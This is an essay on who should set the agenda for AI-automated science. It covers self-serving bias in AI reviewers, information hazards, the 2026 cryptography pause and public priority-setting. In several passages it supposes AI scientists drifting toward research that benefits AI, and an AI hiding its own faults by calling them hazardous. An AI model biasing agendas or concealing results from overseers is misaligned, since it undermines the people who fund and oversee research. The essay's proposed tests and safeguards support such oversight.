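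Science depends on people in a similar way. A funder today relies on scientists who can refuse a project, reviewers who have sick relatives, and patients who can decline to join a trial. If AI systems write the proposals, review them and carry out the work, many of these informal checks disappear, even if the funder's official purpose stays the same.

Small biases can accumulate. Suppose 20% of a budget goes to research that mainly benefits AI systems, and each year's budget follows the previous year's ratings. If AI reviewers overrate that research by 10% every year, its share rises to 39% after ten years and 63% after 20. The share rises by less than two percentage points in the first year, which would be easy to overlook.

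Company incentives also favor AI research. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute saves $100 million from every 1% improvement in efficiency, without having to find a customer. The hypothetical drug for 10 million poor patients, by contrast, would have lost $90 million. AI research also suits AI scientists, because much of it needs no laboratory and can be scored quickly. Of seven AI scientist systems that Luo and colleagues listed in 2025, five worked on computer science, one on biomedicine and one on several fields. People chose those fields, so an agenda full of AI research isn't evidence that AI systems turned it toward their own ends.

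### Would a self-serving agenda be worse than the present one?

Human scientists also favor their own interests. Weinberg expected oceanographers to vote for more oceanography, and he admitted his own bias towards nuclear energy. AI scientists may be easier to correct in some ways, because revising a memo could move nearly all of their projects to societal problems, which no university could do that way.

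But human biases partly cancel out, because oceanographers have to compete with geneticists. In the physics study, AI reviewers from two companies had similar biases, and copies of one model would presumably disagree even less. Human scientists also get sick and pay taxes, so they share some of the public's interests.

A second objection is that a project's subject is a poor guide to whom it serves, because AI research may be good for people. In the malaria example with 50% gains, an agenda that was mostly about AI produced five times as much malaria research. It would also have left patients waiting seven years, and a total measured in years of research doesn't count those who died in the meantime. Research on AI's failures can also protect people directly. The topic chosen in one of Fujimura's runs was whether AI agents check results less carefully when those results support their hypothesis,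 which anyone relying on AI scientists would want to know.

The third objection is that AI systems might have interests that count morally. If so, some research for their benefit would be justified, much as veterinary research is, and a definition of self-serving that considers only people would be too narrow. The systems' own statements don't settle whether they have such interests. Szeider asked each of the six models to rate how much experience the agents in the 18 runs had, from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human adult). GPT-5 gave its own runs a 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own an average of 8.3. Some records received ratings from 1 to 9, depending on which model judged them. If AI interests count, that is a reason to include them openly when setting priorities, but not to let AI systems decide how much weight their own interests deserve.

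### Tests that could detect drift

Laboratories could test whether the model prefers AI topics or is following the wording of its instructions by repeating Fujimura's experiment with controls. They could make eight versions of the instructions by independently varying three parts: the stated readers, the storage limits and the sentence about societal problems. Ten runs of each version, using the same model and stopping once the agent has picked a topic, would take about 80 hours of agent time, since topic selection took between 33 and 72 minutes in the evaluation runs. People who don't know which version produced a question would then classify it. It would point to a preference if AI topics stayed common in all eight versions, but if they appeared only when the stated readers were AI agents, the model would be following the wording. Repeating the experiment with other models would show whether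 they favor the same topics.

AI reviewers need a different test. A funder could write two versions of one proposal, say for compressing images, with the same costs and savings, describing it as a tool for hospitals in the first and a tool for training AI models in the second. If AI reviewers consistently preferred the second version and human experts didn't, the funder would have measured the bias and could correct for it. The funder could test for a preference for AI writing in the same way, by rewriting human proposals in an AI model's style and AI proposals in a human style.

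Funders should also track how much compute goes to work that people will use directly, how much to shared tools, and how much to making AI systems more capable. But these records might not let them tell an AI scientist devoted to malaria from one devoted to itself, because both might spend the first seven years on AI research. The funder could set a date in advance for switching to malaria research and measure the efficiency gain every year until then. If the promised gain was 50% but the measured gain was 10%, the malaria research should start at once.

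Auditors will need more than the finished papers. When Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor look for bad practice in AI-written research, it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone and 74% with the paper, logs and code. For auditing the research agenda, the most useful records may be the questions the AI scientist rejected, with its reasons. If malaria questions were repeatedly rejected because there was no public data, the funder could pay someone to collect it.

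## Which valuable research should wait?

Even an AI scientist that faithfully served people could make a discovery too early. If it learned how a virus might escape existing vaccines before anyone had a better one, the finding could be true and useful to doctors and still leave people worse off. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) can't capture this harm because it is never negative. The proof of this relies on an assumption that fails when other people can use the same information.

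### Why free information can't hurt a lone decision-maker

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person who can make a free observation before a decision should never expect to do worse by making it. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on a lot of evidence to one based on a little, if each is correct given its evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a closely related argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had written another in an unpublished note.

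Hosiasson used the example of a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town, where photographs are possible only in fine weather. Suppose the trip gains £100 if the weather is fine and loses £40 if it rains, and the chance of fine weather is 25%. The trip loses £5 on average, so the photographer should stay at home. Now suppose a free forecast is favourable half of the time, and the chance of fine weather is 50% after a favourable forecast and zero after an unfavourable one. The photographer now goes only after a favourable forecast, when the trip gains £30 on average, so the overall average gain rises from zero to £15.

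The general proof works the same way. Whatever the forecast, the photographer can still do what would have seemed best without it. Choosing the best option after each forecast is therefore at least as good as ignoring the forecasts, and it is better if any forecast would change the decision.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states the proof's assumptions. The decision-maker must learn correctly from the result and then choose the best option, and the observation must not change the situation being observed. Skyrms illustrates a violation of the last assumption with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and proves that it is dry by lighting it.

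### When other people learn it too

Publishing a discovery can change the situation in a similar way, because it changes what other people do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a hospital's record system has a security flaw. Repairing the flaw would cost £1 million, and a break-in would cost £50 million. Without a study, criminals have a 30% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The hospital's expected loss is therefore 0.2 × 0.3 × £50 million, or £3 million. A free study that only the hospital sees cuts this to £0.2 million, the expected cost of the repair. If criminals also see the study and break in before the repair, the expected loss rises to about £10 million, and the hospital can't prevent this by ignoring the study.

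Information can do harm even when nobody misuses it, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in "The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity" (1971). Suppose 100 households know that one of their houses, each worth £100,000, will burn down, but not which. They can insure each other for £1,000 each. If a free test identifies the house before they do, nobody will insure it, and one family will lose the full £100,000. Every household that dislikes risk would therefore vote against the test beforehand.

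*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, or just a general idea. Sometimes the danger comes from drawing attention to something already public. These differences affect what secrecy can achieve. A laboratory can keep a sequence secret, but if the idea is the hazard, even a call for proposals might reveal it.

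### Protection before danger

Permanently banning every dangerous line of research would have serious downsides and is probably impossible. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. "Differential Technology Development" (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, develops this into a principle for funders and governments. It distinguishes technologies that make a risky technology safer, such as catalytic converters for petrol cars, from those that defend against its effects, such as air filters in nearby schools, and those that replace it, such as electric cars.

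Suppose a laboratory can do two projects, one after the other, each taking two years. One would discover how a virus could escape existing vaccines. This knowledge would improve ordinary vaccines enough to save 1,000 lives a year, but it could also be used in an attack. The other project would produce a treatment that works against any such virus. Each year that the attack method exists without the treatment, there is a 1% chance that somebody causes an epidemic that kills a million people.

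If the attack method comes first, the world is exposed for two years. The chance of an epidemic is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, so the expected number of deaths is 19,900. If the treatment comes first and works perfectly, there is no exposure, but the improved vaccines arrive two years late and 2,000 people die who could have lived. Doing the treatment first therefore saves 17,900 lives on average. More generally, protection should come first if

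(1 − (1 − r)ᵀ) × H > B × T

Here r is the yearly risk, T is the number of years between the two discoveries, H is the harm of a disaster, and B is the yearly benefit lost by waiting. The answer depends heavily on r and H:

| Deaths in an epidemic | Yearly risk | Expected deaths if the attack method comes first | Deaths from waiting if the treatment comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1% | 995 | 2,000 |
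| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,999 | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 1% | 19,900 | 2,000 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1,990,000 | 2,000 |

In the second row, the two orders are almost equally good. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about the chance that somebody misuses a discovery, and here that would be enough to change which order is better.

If a treatment prevents only half of the epidemics, the remaining risk is 0.5% a year, or 5,000 expected deaths a year, for as long as the attack method exists. The better vaccines save only 1,000 lives a year, so the attack research should wait until the treatment can prevent at least 90% of epidemics.

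### Harms that nobody can undo

A recoverable disaster is bad in proportion to the damage, but a permanent one also takes away everything that would have come later. Suppose the epidemic would end civilisation, and waiting two years would mean losing two full years of civilisation's benefits. Since 1.99% of 100 years is about two years, waiting is still worthwhile if civilisation would otherwise last more than about 100 years.

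Longtermists think improving the distant future is one of the most important moral priorities, because future people matter as much as we do and could vastly outnumber us. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of permanently losing that future by one percentage point could justify delaying progress by more than 10 million years. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord recommends that humanity first make itself safe from such risks, then take its time deciding what kind of future it wants, and avoid irreversible choices until it has decided.

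Keeping a choice reversible is valuable whether or not one accepts longtermism. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that people who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to do something irreversible. Suppose a method has an 80% chance of being harmless, and publishing it is worth 10 if it is harmless and −40 if it is dangerous. Publishing now is worth zero on average. If a year's study would settle the question and the delay would reduce the value of publishing a harmless method to 9, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9, or 7.2, because the laboratory would publish only if the method were harmless. It couldn't take back a method it had already published. The advantage of waiting disappears if nobody does the study or if officials never lift the one-year delay.

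Longtermist reasoning can also give speculation too much weight. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing 10 million billion future lives counts as 10 million expected deaths, which would outweigh the benefits of almost any medical research. Nobody can confidently estimate a chance that small, and abandoning the medical research might also carry a tiny chance of disaster. A funder could reasonably ask for a specific account of how the harm would happen before basing a decision on such estimates.

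### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Cryptographers have long learned which codes are safe by trying to break them, so the same research can serve attackers and defenders. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They had told the government about the weaknesses, and on 2 December it urged a faster move to post-quantum methods.

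The Trump administration asked AI companies to pause their AI-powered cryptography work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). VandeHei wasn't sure that every company had agreed, but a Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects government communications, was reportedly also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at important findings.

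In their joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but distinguishes it from slowing discovery, since people trust a code because it has survived serious attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

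Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders need to find an attack before they can protect against it. Suppose an American laboratory could find another weakness in month 1, a foreign rival would find it in month 4, and replacing the weak system takes six months. If the replacement can't start until the laboratory finds the weakness, it finishes in month 7, leaving the system exposed for three months. A two-month pause would delay the finish to month 9 and extend the exposure to five months.

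Now suppose the replacement is already under way and will finish in month 7 regardless. Pausing until then still leaves three months of exposure to the rival, but going ahead leaves six if a spy steals the laboratory's result in month 1. Here the pause can help and does little harm.

The weaknesses described in the joint statement are closer to the second case, because post-quantum replacements already exist, which is a reason to postpone looking for more attacks on the old systems. But finding the first weaknesses also helped defenders. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

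The case for pausing research on the replacements is much weaker. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. No production system was affected, so publishing the attack could help people avoid a weak design at little risk. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to get good at this work, because the world was just changing over to new codes. A pause on all cryptography research would also stop tests of proposed replacements.

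Some of the harm may also be permanent. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. New encryption can protect future messages but not messages that adversaries have already copied.

### The case against waiting

Funders often can't tell which research is dangerous. Since Polanyi and Russell couldn't think of a technical use for relativity, a panel of experts would probably have cleared it as harmless. Screening also raises false alarms. Suppose AI scientists propose 100,000 projects, of which 100 are dangerous, and a screen catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would miss ten dangerous projects and flag 5,085 in total, fewer than 2% of them dangerous. Giving each flagged project a short expert review would be much less wasteful than stopping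 them all.

Delay also kills people. In the epidemic example, the 2,000 deaths from waiting are nearly certain if the vaccine estimate is right, while the 19,900 deaths are an average that includes the more likely case in which no disaster happens. The larger number still matters, but this difference is a reason to keep delays short and to fund the protective work well enough to end them. Doubling the speed of the treatment project would halve the deaths from waiting.

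Restrictions can also give a few people power over everyone else. An agency that breaks codes would gain from seeing new weaknesses first, and might be slow to let others repair them. A source in Geo News said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless thinks the government is right to decide who sees such findings and when. Whoever has public authority over research priorities, the people who decide what to withhold shouldn't be the only ones who review the decision.

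Finally, there is a serious possibility that someone else will make the discovery anyway, since two companies separately found weaknesses in the same kind of cryptography. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and one source said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind.

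This is a good argument against stopping, but it strengthens the case for working on protection first. In the epidemic example, suppose a rival will find the attack method after one year whatever the laboratory does. If the laboratory does the attack research first, the treatment arrives in year 4 and the world is exposed for three years, compared with one year if it works on the treatment first.

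### What an AI scientist would need to apply the rule

An AI scientist could estimate some of the quantities in the formula fairly well. It could predict the gap between attack and defence from records of similar projects, and use value-of-information models to estimate the benefits lost by waiting. The yearly risk of misuse is much harder to estimate, because it depends on who could use the result, what equipment they have and whether they want to do harm. Disasters are also too rare to provide much data. Developers could at least test the system's forecasts on more common events, such as how soon criminals exploit newly published software flaws.

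An AI system deciding which research should wait would also need information about what other laboratories are doing, since the effect of waiting depends on when they would make the same discovery. People would have to tell it how to weigh a death this year against a small chance of a permanent loss.

The system would then need ways to act on its answer, such as secure storage for a dangerous result, a private channel to the people who can repair the problem, and a date for reviewing the delay. Its search queries and experiment logs need protection too, since they could reveal the idea even if the system never publishes a paper. The system shouldn't be able to hide a result from the people responsible for overseeing it. Otherwise it could suppress research on its own faults by calling that research hazardous.

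Many laboratories would have to follow the same rule, because a dangerous result can be released by just one of them. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this problem in "The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016). If 100 laboratories hold the same dangerous result, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, there is an 87% chance that at least one will publish it. If the laboratories all relied on copies of one model that made identical judgements, the chance would be only 2%. Shared errors are a drawback when AI scientists review proposals or search for ideas, but here they would make an accidental release less likely. It would be safer to require several different models, and a person, to agree before any laboratory publishes.

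## Who should decide what automated science is for?

If a person has to approve the release of a dangerous result, somebody must choose that person. Every rule for choosing research has the same problem. The value of information depends on how much somebody thinks a year of healthy life is worth, and even Research City has a human mayor who tells the AI judges what to look for. The philosopher Philip Kitcher would give this authority to the public, provided its representatives first learn about the science and listen to each other.

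### Kitcher's well-ordered science

In "Science, Truth, and Democracy" (2001), Kitcher compares scientific theories to maps. A map of a city's sewers and a map of its bus routes can both be accurate, but no map shows everything, and people draw the ones they have a use for. Similarly, a theory can be true regardless of what anyone wants, but its significance depends on human interests, which include curiosity as well as practical needs.

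If that is right, scientists' expertise doesn't entitle them to settle alone what is worth studying. Kitcher imagines an ideal discussion instead:

1. Representatives of the different points of view in a society start with their own wishes for research.
2. Scientists explain what each line of research might achieve, and the representatives revise their wishes. Kitcher calls the results tutored preferences.
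3. The representatives explain their wishes to each other, revise them again and draw up a shared list of the outcomes they want. If they can't agree, they vote.
4. Experts estimate how likely each line of research is to produce those outcomes, and a neutral arbitrator turns the estimates into several possible agendas.
5. The representatives choose a budget and an agenda.

For example, the parents of a child with a genetic disease might first ask for trials of a cure. After learning that nobody knows what the faulty gene does, they might prefer to fund basic biology. They might give up part of that money after hearing from farmers whose crops are failing. Kitcher calls science well ordered if its agenda matches the one such a discussion would produce, even if the discussion never takes place.

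Kitcher rejects a simple vote on research because he worries that ignorant majorities might abandon valuable work they didn't understand. The tutoring is meant to prevent this, but the scientists who do it may favour their own fields, as Weinberg feared expert panels would.

The full discussion is also impossible to hold. Kitcher treats it as a standard for judging real institutions rather than a plan for one. In "Science in a Democratic Society" (2011), he suggests approximating it with small groups of citizens whom scientists brief at length. He draws on James Fishkin's deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people question experts before giving their opinions. His reply is reasonable, but an ideal nobody can observe is hard to apply. A health minister and a physicist could each sincerely claim the ideal representatives would agree with them.

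Another objection is that letting representatives choose research directions would limit scientists' freedom, which Polanyi thought science couldn't do without. Kitcher replies that freedom of inquiry isn't absolute, because it rests on a more basic freedom to decide how to live, which some research can threaten for other people. Well-informed representatives would also know how often undirected research has led to useful results, so they would have a reason to let scientists spend part of the budget as they choose. Unless AI systems turn out to have interests of their own, the objection is weaker when they do the research, because they have no vocation to lose.

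### What patients and citizens choose

Several organisations already run smaller versions of this discussion. The James Lind Alliance, founded in Britain in 2004, brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. A survey collects questions, and staff remove any that existing research has answered. A second survey shortens the list, and the three groups rank what is left at a workshop. Drug companies and researchers who don't treat patients have no vote.

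In 2015 Sally Crowe and colleagues compared the priorities of 14 of these partnerships with registered trials for the same conditions. Drugs, vaccines and similar products made up 18% of the treatments that patients and clinicians had prioritised, 37% of those in non-commercial trials and 86% of those in commercial trials. In 2000 Deborah Tallon and colleagues had found an even wider gap for osteoarthritis of the knee. Over 80% of trials tested drugs, but only 9% of patients wanted more research on drugs. Many preferred research on physiotherapy, surgery or ways of coping.

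The commercial figure is unsurprising because companies can patent drugs but not exercise programmes. The non-commercial figure is more informative because those funders didn't need to make a profit, yet they still tested drugs about twice as often as they would have if they had followed the priorities. However, patients may have asked for less drug research because companies already do so much of it. People who volunteer for a priority-setting exercise also aren't a random sample of patients.

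A method from the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) relies on experts but makes their reasoning explicit. The experts consider whether research can answer a question, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would reduce inequality. A "yes" counts as 1, a "no" as 0 and "undecided" as 0.5, and the averages become scores out of 100. Then

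priority = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

Here is how the weights could change the choice between two hypothetical projects:

| | New vaccine | Better delivery of an old vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 60 | 90 |
| Effective | 80 | 60 |
| Deliverable | 50 | 80 |
| Disease prevented | 90 | 50 |
| Less inequality | 50 | 70 |
| **Priority with equal weights** | 66 | 70 |
| **Priority if disease prevented counts triple** | 73 | 64 |

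Even if the experts agree on every score, somebody still has to decide how much each criterion counts. CHNRI's designers wanted a wider group, including members of the public, to set these weights, but many exercises have skipped that step.

When 91 experts used the method to score 205 questions about newborn health and stillbirth, nine of the top ten were about delivering existing treatments better. By contrast, Jef Leroy and colleagues found in 2007 that 97% of the child-health grants they examined from two major funders were for developing new technologies. The comparison is rough because the grants and questions covered different years and problems, but it suggests that researchers may choose differently when they have to consider delivery and inequality explicitly.

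The best-known example outside medicine is from Denmark, where in 1987 a small panel of lay people studied gene technology, questioned experts and wrote recommendations. The Danish parliament then decided not to fund genetic engineering of animals in a national biotechnology programme. In 2008 a British research council consulted the public before opening a funding call on nanotechnology in medicine. Participants liked devices that would help them manage their own health but were wary of devices that would diagnose and treat them automatically.

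The Netherlands went further in 2015 by inviting anyone to submit questions for a national research agenda. People and organisations sent in about 11,700, and experts condensed them into 140. This shows that the public can contribute to an agenda for all of science, although experts did much of the sorting. The 140 questions were also not weighted, so a funder still has to make most of the choices.

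### Should people decide even if AI is better at science?

Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that public control of research will still be worthwhile once AI systems do science better than people. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, so that their argument will still hold as models improve. This assumption is only about competence and leaves open whether AI shares human values.

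They argue that one indispensable aim of science is for people to understand the world, in the service of human ends. This leads to a two-part test for handing a research task to AI:

- **Human understanding:** the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and challenge the results independently, and must keep the skills to do so.
- **Human direction:** accountable people must judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

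In the second part, public institutions and the communities that research affects set its goals and priorities, while researchers choose hypotheses and methods. An AI system may propose questions, but a named researcher must take responsibility for each one that a team pursues, give reasons for pursuing it, and have real power to reject it.

The first part creates extra research. Heidari and Mohseni call a finding verified once it passes checks that the community accepts, and understood only if people can also explain, defend and challenge it. A computer-checked proof that nobody can follow is verified but not understood. They want funders to pay people to explain such findings, starting with those whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse and those that many other findings rely on.

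Money spent on explaining a cure that already works can't go towards finding the next one, and Heidari and Mohseni concede that they can't remove this cost altogether. They reduce it by letting doctors use a treatment that has passed clinical trials even if no one yet understands how it works, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. In an emergency, people would still choose the question, but a team could leave the investigation and interpretation entirely to AI. The stakes would have to be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives would have to agree democratically, and the team would have to disclose what it had done. Explaining the results would then become a priority.

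Suppose this shortcut would bring forward a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year. If the representatives take three months to approve it, about 250 people die because of the wait. A society could avoid most of those deaths by agreeing in advance on which emergencies qualify.

### How far does the election analogy reach?

Heidari and Mohseni also consider an AI that understands human values perfectly. Scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from the people affected, so such an AI might serve the public better than they do. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that proposes agendas but don't think it should make the final decision. They argue that even if an AI could predict an election's result with certainty, announcing the winner wouldn't replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. People also form their values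 partly through deliberation, so there may be no fixed answer for the AI to discover beforehand.

The analogy works well for broad priorities, such as how to divide a budget between medicine and physics. People who lose that argument have a better reason to accept the result if they had a chance to win. But voters leave small decisions, such as where to put a bus stop, to the government they elect. Heidari and Mohseni would likewise reserve full deliberation for important decisions and let people delegate many routine ones to AI, as long as people set the standards and can overrule it.

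The authority of elections doesn't support their rule that a named researcher must answer for every question. If considering a question properly takes an hour and a researcher works 1,600 hours a year, a million questions would occupy 625 researchers for a year. People's values would hardly differ on many of those questions, such as which of two similar proteins to test first. The rule may still be useful for assigning responsibility when something goes wrong.

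Research agendas also depend on facts that voting can't change. The winner of an election is whoever gets the most votes under the rules, but a vote for a malaria vaccine can't make an unworkable design work. Kitcher's procedure separates what people want from what is feasible by having representatives choose the outcomes and experts estimate the chances of achieving them. An AI system could take over the experts' estimates and the arbitrator's calculations without deciding what anyone should want.

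Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher in support of deliberation, but his standard is in some tension with the analogy. Under his 2001 definition, science is well ordered if its agenda matches the one that the ideal discussion would produce, so an AI that predicted the outcome perfectly could make science well ordered without anyone meeting. Heidari and Mohseni's case for a real discussion therefore depends on their separate argument that a society governs itself only if its members decide together what to pursue.

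Nobody could trust an AI system's prediction of what a citizens' panel would conclude without testing it against real panels. A government could run 20 panels a year and have the system predict each one's conclusion in advance. If the predictions were nearly always right, officials could reasonably use them for smaller decisions that would never get a panel, and keep running panels on the larger ones.

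### Would the person in charge really decide?

Human direction means little if people adopt whatever the AI suggests. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether they do, using 50 people experienced in estimating causal effects from data. Each participant analysed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, two options were defensible, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The agent made the best honest case it could for that option, and participants didn't know about the coin flip.

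Participants followed the agent's random preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half then rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake. But a named researcher could satisfy Heidari and Mohseni's rule by giving sincere reasons for a choice that the AI had in effect made. However, the trial concerned methods of analysis, and people may hold firmer views about which topics matter.

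*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring possible directions, the scientists often asked the AI what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. The AI still has a good deal of influence in the second case, because a scientist's own question may come from a direction the AI suggested earlier.

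Scientists disagree about which parts of research to keep for themselves. In November 2026, Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* reported interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many welcomed help with time-consuming work such as processing data and writing code. They wanted to be able to check an agent's work, protect private data, avoid bias, see what the agent had done, and know who was responsible for the result. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), the scientists set different limits. A biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results.

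Ai2 concluded that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on. Its study, which it described as exploratory, drew on 17 people from an existing network. They can't represent scientists in general, or patients and taxpayers, whom Kitcher would want included in the discussion.

A panel could guard against deferring to AI by writing down its priorities before seeing the AI's proposals, then recording what it changes and why. A funder could also give two panels AI advisers that favour different but defensible agendas. If each panel ended up with its own adviser's agenda, the funder would know that the advisers had made the decision.

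### Who sets the agenda now?

Governments and companies are making many of the largest decisions about AI-driven science without panels. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) argues that a few political and industrial actors are capturing the scientific agenda. Its main example is the Genesis Mission, a US government programme launched in November 2025 to double scientific productivity within a decade using AI. Jeannot expects research outside such a programme to remain permitted but to be slower, less visible and harder to fund. He also expects the computers and laboratories that one government builds to constrain what later governments can do.

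Official documents support parts of this argument, but Jeannot's figure for the cost of the infrastructure, tens of billions of dollars, looks too high. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), over 15 federal agencies had committed a total of more than $5 billion by July. Jeannot may be counting the value of existing laboratories and supercomputers, but the essay gives no breakdown.

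The claim that Genesis leaves out climate science is mostly right. None of the 26 challenges in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* has climate in its title, and one aims partly to recover more oil and gas. But another, on water supplies for energy production, would use the department's Earth system model to study clouds and the water cycle and to make forecasts weeks to years ahead. The White House has since added a project on NASA's data that includes Earth science. Some of this work could help climate researchers. The documents give no reason for the omission, so they don't show whether it was deliberate, as Jeannot believes.

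A small group set the overall agenda. The executive order (Federal Register, 2025) lists the programme's purposes, which include national security, "energy dominance" and technological dominance. It gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least 20 challenges in areas such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025), which leaves little time for public deliberation.

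Many more people had a say in the individual projects. The Department of Energy selected 278 proposals after expert review, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. The total had reached 297 by October, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

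The agenda is also broader than Jeannot suggests. At least six of the 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons or nuclear threats, but another includes the question of why there is more matter than antimatter, which has no obvious military or commercial use. In July the White House added childhood cancer and chronic disease. So a central agenda can broaden within months, though the same few offices decide when it does.

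Companies lead few of the projects but provide a lot of the resources. The American Institute of Physics reports that members of the Genesis consortium pledged over $800 million, compared with over $250 million from the department's own budget for research awards. Some of the pledges may be in kind, such as Google's $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. Scientists who rely on a company's models may find some questions easier to pursue than others. One political scientist Ai2 interviewed feared that limits on what AI systems will discuss could obstruct research into political violence and human rights abuses. Heidari and Mohseni recommend open or publicly governed models for this reason.

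It isn't clear whether Genesis is taking money from other research. If it is, that would be the best evidence for Jeannot's larger worry. Darío Gil, who leads the programme, has disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). According to AIP, the president requested a 15% cut to the department's Office of Science, but a House of Representatives committee proposed a 1% increase and asked for a briefing on future support for Genesis. The think tank IFP wants Congress to require concrete goals from the programme before supporting it, which would at least give elected representatives something to judge it by.

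### Central direction, public panels or many funders?

Central direction suits research that needs scale or speed. Genesis can combine supercomputers and data from over 15 agencies, and a government can redirect such a programme quickly in an epidemic. But if the central office overlooks something, the whole programme may miss it, and a change of government can reverse priorities that need decades of steady work.

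Public panels are better placed to decide the relative importance of different aims because they can include the people who will live with the results. But they are slow and can consider perhaps a few dozen options, not a million. They can also neglect minorities. A panel of 100 randomly chosen people will probably include nobody with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, so patients with rare diseases would need reserved seats or separate funding.

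Ideas that most experts dislike are more likely to get funded when there are many independent funders. Suppose each of 20 funders has a 10% chance of backing an unfashionable project. If they decide independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will back it, compared with 10% if a single agency decides. However, each funder would have only a twentieth of the single agency's budget, which may be too little for a particle accelerator. Having many funders also doesn't guarantee that any of them will cover an obvious need, as the neglect of yaws shows.

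A country could combine these arrangements. Panels could set rough shares of the public budget for broad aims, a central agency could run the shared computers and laboratories, and independent funders could choose the projects, with some money reserved for ideas outside the panels' aims. AI systems could estimate the costs and chances of success for all of them. But if all 20 funders used the same model to rank proposals, the chance that at least one would back the unfashionable project could fall from 88% back towards 10%. The funders would need to use different models, or leave some choices to people who haven't seen the rankings.
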